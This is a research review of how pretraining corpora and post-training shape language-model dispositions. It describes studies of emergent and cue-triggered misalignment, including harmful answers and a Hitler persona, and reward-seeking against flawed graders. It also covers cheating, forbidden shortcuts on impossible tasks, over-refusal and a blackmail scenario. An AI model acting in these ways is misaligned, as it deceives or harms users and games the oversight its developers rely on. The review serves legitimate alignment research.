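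GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

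The drop is less surprising if we count only the examples that distinguish the two motives, all of which favoured price. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, just as CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end fit both goals. Similarly, a few badly judged examples in post-training could outweigh a large body of documents if the other post-training examples don't distinguish the motives.

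In conversation, the altered model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. They raised charter-following in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from demonstrations, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The documents also helped only partly with rules that the examples never demonstrated. In one experiment where the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For another Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%.

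Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, on a simple task, and expect leading companies to have better methods. Their results still show that an effect that survives ordinary post-training can disappear when the post-training is slightly different.

### Toxic text and the hygiene hypothesis

In many of Tice and colleagues' good examples, an AI considered a harmful action and rejected it, so the model learned about misconduct along with restraint. Removing everything harmful from a corpus might also remove something a model needs.

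The hygiene hypothesis in medicine is a similar idea. In 1989 the epidemiologist David Strachan found that British children with more older siblings had less hay fever, and he suggested that infections caught from siblings protected them. Graham Rook later proposed the "old friends" hypothesis, in which the protection comes from microbes and worms that lived with people throughout human evolution. In his view, the immune system needs contact with them to learn what to tolerate, and without it may attack pollen or the body's own tissues. Measles does not count as an old friend because it could persist only once people lived in large settlements.

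A comparison of two American farming communities with similar ancestry supports the hypothesis. Asthma is about four times as common among Hutterite children, whose families use industrial farming methods, as among Amish children, who grow up close to farm animals. In experiments, dust from Amish homes protected mice against asthma-like symptoms. In Cofnas's terms, a trait fails to develop properly because its usual input is missing.

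In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text could be useful training data for a language model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus. They then used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained on the clean corpus with those trained on the corpus containing 10% toxic text, using ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

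| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic posts alone made the model worse, but every treatment then worked better. The largest gains came from steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Strong steering damaged the model's general ability to predict text, especially in the version trained on toxic posts. Weak steering of that version left less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model and did much less damage. The benefit of steering shrank when more than about 10% of the training text was toxic.

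Li and colleagues explain the improvement by how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to every other, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. Three concepts in two dimensions can at best have an entanglement of 0.5 each. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model 10 units away from it also moves some other concept by 8 units. At 0.4, the side effect is 4.

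Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern in a tiny network became less entangled as they added more examples of it. They found indirect evidence of the same effect in Olmo-1B, where linear probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic text. However, they kept the amount of clean text constant, so the toxic corpora were also longer than the clean one. Adding the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show how much of the benefit depends on toxicity.

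Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, their model trained with added stories of bad AIs made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, though more than the one trained with good examples. But when they added the bad stories only late in training, some of the harm persisted.

Filtering has worked well for a different purpose, keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models knew much less about the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on unrelated ones.

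The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one such safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. However, the filtered models could answer questions when the relevant passage was in their context, so filtering offers little protection if an agent can search the web.

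The two studies are compatible because Li and colleagues measured how often a model wrote toxic text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured what a model knew. Ordinary vocabulary and grammar are enough to compose an insult but not to work out a laboratory procedure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering keeps a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but that a model may need to recognise a harmful tendency to suppress it. They cite Maini and colleagues, who found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training.

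The hygiene hypothesis fits neither study closely. It concerns an immune system that attacks harmless things, and the equivalent failure in a language model is over-refusal. To test the comparison, researchers could train models with and without harmful text, give them the same safety training, and count how often each refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues' result is more like vaccination, except that the exposure protected the model only after further treatment.

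### Bad examples and their context

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad example had produced broad misconduct.

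The examples may change what the model infers about the character it is playing. Suppose a malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of their programs, while a well-meaning one leaves such a flaw in 1% of theirs. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that its author is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, a well-meaning programmer would supply it too, so the program is no evidence of malice. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the idea would explain why Betley and colleagues found no broad misconduct when the requests mentioned a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

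Inoculation prompting uses the same principle. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as permission to cheat on a programming task, then leave it out when the model is in use. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another result from that work, in which documents that broke the conceptual link between cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broad misconduct. This is good evidence that the misconduct depends on an association learned from the corpus. Tice and colleagues' general examples of good AI conduct gave no such protection.

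Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that common remedies can leave misconduct in place for situations that resemble the bad examples. They asked treated models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data:

| Model and bad examples | Remedy | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
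|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Four safe recipes for each poisonous one | 0% | Up to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Four helpful chats for each coding example | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 10,000 helpful chats afterwards | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | Requests that gave a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

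For the insecure-code models in the middle two rows, the cue was an instruction to fill in a code template. Their answers were not about code, but they were as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment. Training on helpful chats after the bad examples nearly removed the misconduct, while mixing the two mostly confined it to prompts that looked like programming. GPT-4o seemed safe on the standard questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

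A simple reason is that all the insecure answers were to programming requests and all the good ones were to chats, so a model could reduce its loss by behaving badly only around code. The trap account from the CoinRun experiments suggests mixing good and bad answers to requests of exactly the same form. The format would then no longer predict which answers were bad, though the model might misbehave occasionally on all kinds of requests.

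Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers when given innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which it had not done before the training.

In another experiment, researchers tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against examples that made it adopt Hitler's identity. Without an instruction, models that had not been inoculated claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers, while most inoculated models rarely or never did. When given the inoculation prompt, however, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in nearly all answers. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the identity back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of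 its wording brought the identity back.

These were small training runs on demonstrations, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that wrote out their reasoning. Reasoning seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on trivia answers that another model had deliberately made false, along with an instruction asking for false answers. When they later repeated that instruction, 3.1% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful if the training examples had included reasoning, 6.3% if the researchers had removed the reasoning, and 18.4% if the examples had been written without any.

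Agents are especially prone to this problem because a coding agent constantly receives inputs that look like programming data. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chats removed misconduct in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some agentic tests. As in the blackmail scenario, good conduct was tied to the setting where the model had learned it.

### Text written by other models

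In all these experiments, people changed the training data on purpose. Models also change the data that later models learn from. Biologists call a similar process niche construction. Beavers build dams that create ponds, and natural selection then favours beavers that do well in ponds. An organism's ancestors can therefore help create its environment of adaptedness.

Dalla Riva applies the term to language models. The text that models write enters later corpora, and the software they write becomes part of the world those corpora describe. A model could therefore match its training data perfectly while the data drifted away from anything people would have written. Reports of model misconduct also enter corpora. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included reports of it.

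Developers now use this process deliberately. Other language models wrote the almost 15 million invented documents used by Tice and colleagues, and Claude wrote its own advice examples for Kutasov and colleagues. The quality of Claude's examples made a large difference. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and leaving that step out raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%.

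Whether a model learns from its own text or another model's also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers written either by itself or by Qwen3-32B, again with an instruction that asked for false answers. When they later repeated the instruction, the model trained on its own answers responded harmfully to 11.6% of unrelated questions, and the model trained on Qwen's to 21.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer harmful responses after training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not. Across a wider range of training texts, harmful responses became more common as the text became less probable under the model being trained. One possible reason is that more probable text requires smaller changes to the weights.

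A model's own text can still reinforce its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to be more consistent can amplify its existing misconduct. This could happen, for example, when a model is trained on the majority of its own answers. If it gives a bad answer 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is bad about 68% of the time, so the training would make the bad answer more common. If it starts at 40%, the majority is bad about 32% of the time, and the same training would make the bad answer less common.

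Traits can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on through lists of numbers, provided the model trained on the lists had started from the same weights. IBM's finding that models trained on a cheating model's output cheated more may have a simpler explanation, since the training examples could have contained cheating. A developer who checks model-written data for signs of bad conduct can catch examples of cheating, but probably not traits passed on through seemingly unrelated text.

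Repeated training on model-written text can also make models lose rare patterns. Suppose a pattern occurs in one document out of 10,000, and a model writes 20,000 documents for its successor. Even if the model reproduces the pattern at that rate, there is a 13.5% chance that none of the documents contains it. A successor trained only on those documents then can't learn it. Gene variants disappear from small populations by the same kind of chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described such losses in 2024 as "model collapse". Later experiments found that developers can largely prevent it by adding model-written text to the human-written text instead of replacing it.

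## Whether mismatches can be predicted before they are seen

McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's weakness on rare tasks before they tested it, but most mismatch explanations of model failures came after the failures. A critic can object that such explanations are worthless because training always differs from use in some way, so anyone who looks for a difference to blame will find one. Having six patterns to choose from makes this easier. If each pattern had an independent 20% chance of seeming to fit a failure by luck, at least one would seem to fit about 74% of failures (1 − 0.8^6).

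### Storytelling in biology

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised this objection against evolutionary biologists in their 1979 paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Any dome that rests on arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the arches around the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a purpose for each. They said that when one story failed, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind, and seldom considered that the trait might be a by-product, an accident or a result of limits in the body plan.

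Language models also have by-products, which are traits that training did not select for. For example, they have trouble with spelling because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. An account that explains every disposition as a result of selection will be wrong about these cases.

Defenders of adaptive explanations reply that these explanations can be tested, and that some were proposed before the evidence was collected. In 1891, before any kibbutz existed, the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood feel little attraction to one another. If so, even unrelated children who grow up together should avoid one another as partners. Joseph Shepher later examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people raised on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same childhood group, none of whom had spent all of their first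 six years together. The question is still open, because Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed former kibbutz children in 2009 and found that some had felt strong attraction to their peers. But the marriage records could have contradicted Westermarck's idea, and Gould and Lewontin had objected that other adaptive explanations lacked such a test.

Critics also complain that nobody knows enough about the Pleistocene to derive predictions from it. Tooby and Cosmides answer that a prediction requires knowing only the properties relevant to one trait, and some of those are beyond doubt. For example, ancestral infants depended on adults for years, and nobody ate refined sugar. This answer works for properties that were always present or always absent, but much less well when the prediction depends on how often something happened, as the dispute over ancient famines shows.

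### What researchers can count

A developer can measure frequencies in its training corpus, but outsiders usually can't. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, ran into this limit when they tried to replicate an OpenAI result. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved a model's results on several alignment tests. The details of OpenAI's scenarios and data are unknown, so Samyani and Jozdien used substitutes. They reproduced the main results in gpt-oss-20b but got much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Anyone with OpenAI's data could check the first explanation by training the same models on it.

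The corpus is also a smaller part of a model's environment of adaptedness than it used to be. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current reinforcement learning uses about a million environments, each a task with its surroundings and a way of scoring it, and that this stage now generally uses more computation than pretraining. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, had less than four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500. The reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time and included more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Because the model writes these attempts during training, a developer who kept the tasks but threw away the attempts could not tell afterwards what training had rewarded.

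Keeping training data secret also makes bad predictions harder to refute. When GPT-4's cipher results didn't fully match the frequencies in the public C4 corpus, McCoy and colleagues suggested that its real training data might have had a different mix. They may well be right, but anyone can explain away any failed prediction this way as long as the real counts stay hidden.

### What an advance prediction must name

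The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describe a way to make one kind of prediction. The researcher picks a capability and describes training that seems to reward its use, such as rewarding a model whenever it approaches a red object. The researcher then predicts that the model will do something else, such as approach purple objects, and shows that it does. The method usefully requires a specific prediction, so "the model will do something odd" would not count.

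A mismatch prediction also has to cover the move from training to use. It should name the disposition, the training statistic behind it, the change in deployment, the direction of the error, and a result that would refute it. Someone has to write it down before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to remember only the forecasts that came true. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked twelve collaborators for forecasts before giving AI agents two research questions. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the program that ran them.

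### A worked example: impossible tasks

Developers have a reason to train models on solvable tasks. If a task is impossible and nothing else earns credit, every attempt scores zero, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from it. But users may ask for things the agent can't do, such as finding a file that no longer exists or fixing a fault in software it isn't allowed to change.

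| Part of the prediction | Example |
|---|---|
| Disposition | Continuing after repeated failures, when the agent could report that the task is impossible |
| Training statistic | 1% of scored tasks are impossible and give credit for an honest report |
| Change in deployment | 30% of tasks are impossible |
| Direction of error | Too many attempts, and more forbidden methods among the later ones |
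| Refuting result | Copies trained with more impossible tasks persist just as long |

Bayes' rule gives a rough size for the effect. Let s be the share of impossible tasks, and assume that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. After n failures,

odds that the task is impossible = s / (1 − s) × 1 / 0.8^n.

When s, the share of tasks that are impossible, is 30%, as in deployment, a task is more likely to be impossible than possible after 4 failures, but when s is 1%, as in training, this takes 21 failures. After ten failures, an agent perfectly adapted to its training would put the chance that the task is impossible at about 9%, when in deployment it is 80%.

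To test this, a laboratory could train three copies of one model on tasks of which 1%, 10% and 30% are impossible, then give each copy the same new tasks, half of them impossible, from a kind of work none had practised. By the formula, the copies should give up after about 21, 10 and 4 failures respectively. Those numbers depend on the invented 20%, and a model need not follow Bayes' rule, so the prediction is only that copies trained on a larger share of impossible tasks give up sooner. It is wrong if all the copies persist equally long or if the 30% copy persists longest.

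Another copy would show whether the credit matters. It would also get 30% impossible tasks, but no credit for reporting them and no way to cheat. Since those tasks teach it nothing, it should persist about as long as the 1% copy. If it gives up early anyway, something other than reward has changed its behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face can't serve as evidence here, because the prediction borrows its idea from the agents with impossible tasks.

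### Shortcuts and underspecification

Two accounts from machine learning explain many of the same failures without biology. One is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy feature that happens to go with the right answer in training. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. This worked because pneumonia was far more common among one hospital's X-rays than another's.

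Shortcut learning describes the same pattern as an evolutionary trap. Both accounts predict failure when the feature no longer goes with the correct answer, and the remedy in both is to break the correlation in training. The agents that ran past the coin are a standard example of either. Biology adds vocabulary and some well-studied cases for this pattern, but an engineer could make the same predictions without it. Shortcut learning explains less about the impossible tasks, where the agent may read every feature correctly and still misjudge how often such tasks occur.

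Several different models often fit the same training data equally well, a problem called underspecification. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that copies of a network that differed only in their random starting point could score the same on ordinary tests but behave differently under unusual conditions. A failure that comes from underspecification should therefore appear in some retrained copies and not others, whereas a disposition that training selected should appear in nearly all of them and cause errors in the same direction.

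In the worked example, a laboratory could train ten copies of the model at each share of impossible tasks. If the 1% copies gave up after anywhere from 3 to 40 failures and the 30% copies did the same, chance would explain most of the variation. If the two groups hardly overlapped, the share of impossible tasks would explain most of it. Few of the experiments on large models include such repeats, because each copy is expensive to train, so the results often can't distinguish between the two explanations.

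### The kind of character who would say that

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, proposes a rival account that makes more distinctive predictions. In this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

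This explains some results that mismatch doesn't. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The number of states is a familiar question, so a mismatch between training and deployment doesn't explain the error. In another experiment, researchers trained a model only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers.

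The persona account also fits better with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised people with dilemmas reduced its own misconduct as an agent. A mismatch account based on how closely training resembles use would have predicted a greater reduction from the much larger set of scenarios similar to the test.

Other findings are hard to explain in terms of characters. The small Qwen model that learned to choose option A picked or avoided a harmful action depending on its position in the list. It is hard to imagine a person, or even a fictional villain, with such values. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike any human or fictional character would count against their account, but add that it is often hard to tell whether a given behaviour counts for or against it. The storytelling objection therefore applies to their account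 too, since the corpus contains so many characters that one can be found to match most kinds of conduct.

To test the two accounts against each other on the impossible tasks, researchers could train the 1% copy further on chats, without tools, in which an assistant frankly admits that it can't answer something and explains why. If training selects a character, the copy should also give up sooner when working as an agent, but if persistence depends on how often tasks were impossible, the chats should make little difference.

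Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and ask how well it will hold up as reinforcement learning grows. Commenting on the persona selection model, a reader compares this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which agent training changes models substantially as it overtakes pretraining in computation. Lambert estimates that agent training already uses more. If characters from the corpus lose influence as a result, the persona account should predict the behavior of later models less well than that of earlier ones.

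### Whether varied training helps

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that. Covering more settings in training should reduce failures in settings that would otherwise be missed, but this prediction makes that remedy look less safe.

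An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explores the idea in a toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how it will be graded (reward-seeking) or does not, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it scores better from the start or because it improves faster with practice. With many environments, the outcome also depends on how much practice in one carries over to the others.

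A simplified version of the argument needs only one formula. Divide T attempts equally among N environments, and let c be the fraction of practice that carries over from one environment to another. The effective practice in each is

(T / N) × (1 + (N − 1)c).

If a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment, it gets up to 10,000 chances to practice any strategy that works there. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 chances to practice a trick that works in just one of them, but about 5,000 to practice a strategy that works in half of them (c = 0.5). Varied training environments therefore greatly reduce practice of narrow tricks, including most of the shortcuts that lead to traps, and reduce practice of general strategies much less.

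In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still come to dominate if there were more environments. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking scores better on average and carries over at least as well as the alternatives. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking.

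The same is true of doing what the user wants. If that and reward-seeking carry over equally well, the choice between them depends on how often graders reward something other than what the user wants. Suppose 2% of environments have a flawed grader. A single environment then probably has a sound one, and both strategies earn the same reward. Among 100 environments, there is an 87% chance that at least one has a flawed grader, and reward-seeking earns more in those that do. With a million environments, nobody can inspect every grader by hand.

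Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total computation for each copy. They could then measure the error rate on unfamiliar tasks, and how much behaviour changes when invented documents alter the model's beliefs about its grader, the method Højmark and colleagues used.

| Measure, as the number of environments rises | Mismatch account | Trait selection |
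|---|---|---|
| Errors on unfamiliar tasks | Fall | May also fall |
| Response to beliefs about the grader | No reason to rise | Rises |

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that scores only outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, and reward-seeking did increase over the o3 run. But their four checkpoints differed in how much training the model had received and were not designed to vary the number of environments, so the second row of the table is still unresolved.

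If that row shows a rise, a defender of the mismatch account could reply that reward-seeking is itself a mismatch, since it served the model in training and misfires where no grader exists. That may be true, but the account would then fit either result, which is Gould and Lewontin's complaint. The experiment can test the account only if the defender commits to a prediction beforehand. The more defensible prediction is that variety reduces failures caused by cues and frequencies but does nothing about a mistaken judge.

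Two complications could keep a test from giving a clear result. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions*, a LessWrong post, argues that mixed training produces generalists only under some conditions. If a model can tell the environments apart, it may learn a separate policy for each and so generalise less than the number of environments suggests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives, with no special status among them. A model might instead pursue the return on each individual action, for example. A test built around what the grader rewards could miss some of these motives.

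### Success far from the corpus

An account of failure should also predict where models won't fail. AI systems proved several major open theorems in 2026, although the proof of an open theorem is by definition absent from the training data, so models do not simply do worse the further they get from that data. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September and had an answer 88 hours later. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents' computer-checked proof shows that they can under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

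There is a dispute over how far work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others guided OpenAI to its starting point, so the method may have been closer to existing mathematics than the result was. Even so, the simplest version of the mismatch account, that distance from the corpus predicts failure, is wrong.

A better version is limited to the features of the environment that are relevant to the disposition. The rules of valid inference are the same in new proofs as in old ones, and a proof checker gives the same verdicts in use as in training. On this view, the agents were never far from their environment of adaptedness in the relevant respects.

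Reliable checking also makes many attempts more useful. In 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right, about two will be right on average, and there is an 86% chance of at least one. A perfect checker would find any right answer. A judge that accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the two right ones, so an accepted answer would have only about a 2% chance of being correct. The agents that found the proof shared work and weren't independent, but like the perfect checker, they could reliably discard errors.

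This version was fitted to the success after it happened, so it needs to be tested on other cases. It implies that agents should do much worse on equally new work that has no reliable checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI does much better when its results can be checked than when a task is open-ended, and that this gap is widening. Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 took on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' results and, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

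The agents handled the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors. But they rejected their most ambitious ideas based on underpowered tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not rethink the research design.

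Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, since mathematicians had failed at Navier–Stokes for generations, while the research in the two papers took only months. Resources might explain it, since ten thousand agents working for 88 hours come to about 6,000 times as many agent-hours as one agent working for six days. But both research agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

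The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them harsher. Two papers are also a small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults, but stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. Agents can also complete some tasks that have no benchmark. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. That job was long and messy, but it was clear whether the app ran and whether the store accepted it.

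Dense, checkable feedback is therefore a plausible explanation of the gap. It may have trained better habits, such as testing each step and abandoning a line of argument that fails, or it may only filter out bad attempts while the agents are working. Only the first explanation involves adaptation, since filtering would help any system that guesses often enough.

Testing agents without the checker would help to separate these explanations. The agents would get new theorems and submit one final proof of each, with no automatic checking before submission. If they still did far better than chance and filtering would suggest, training would have given them an ability that doesn't depend on the checker. A second group could keep the checker but work in a branch of mathematics absent from their scored tasks. The mismatch account predicts that this group will still succeed as long as the rules of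 proof are the same, so a collapse in their success would refute it.
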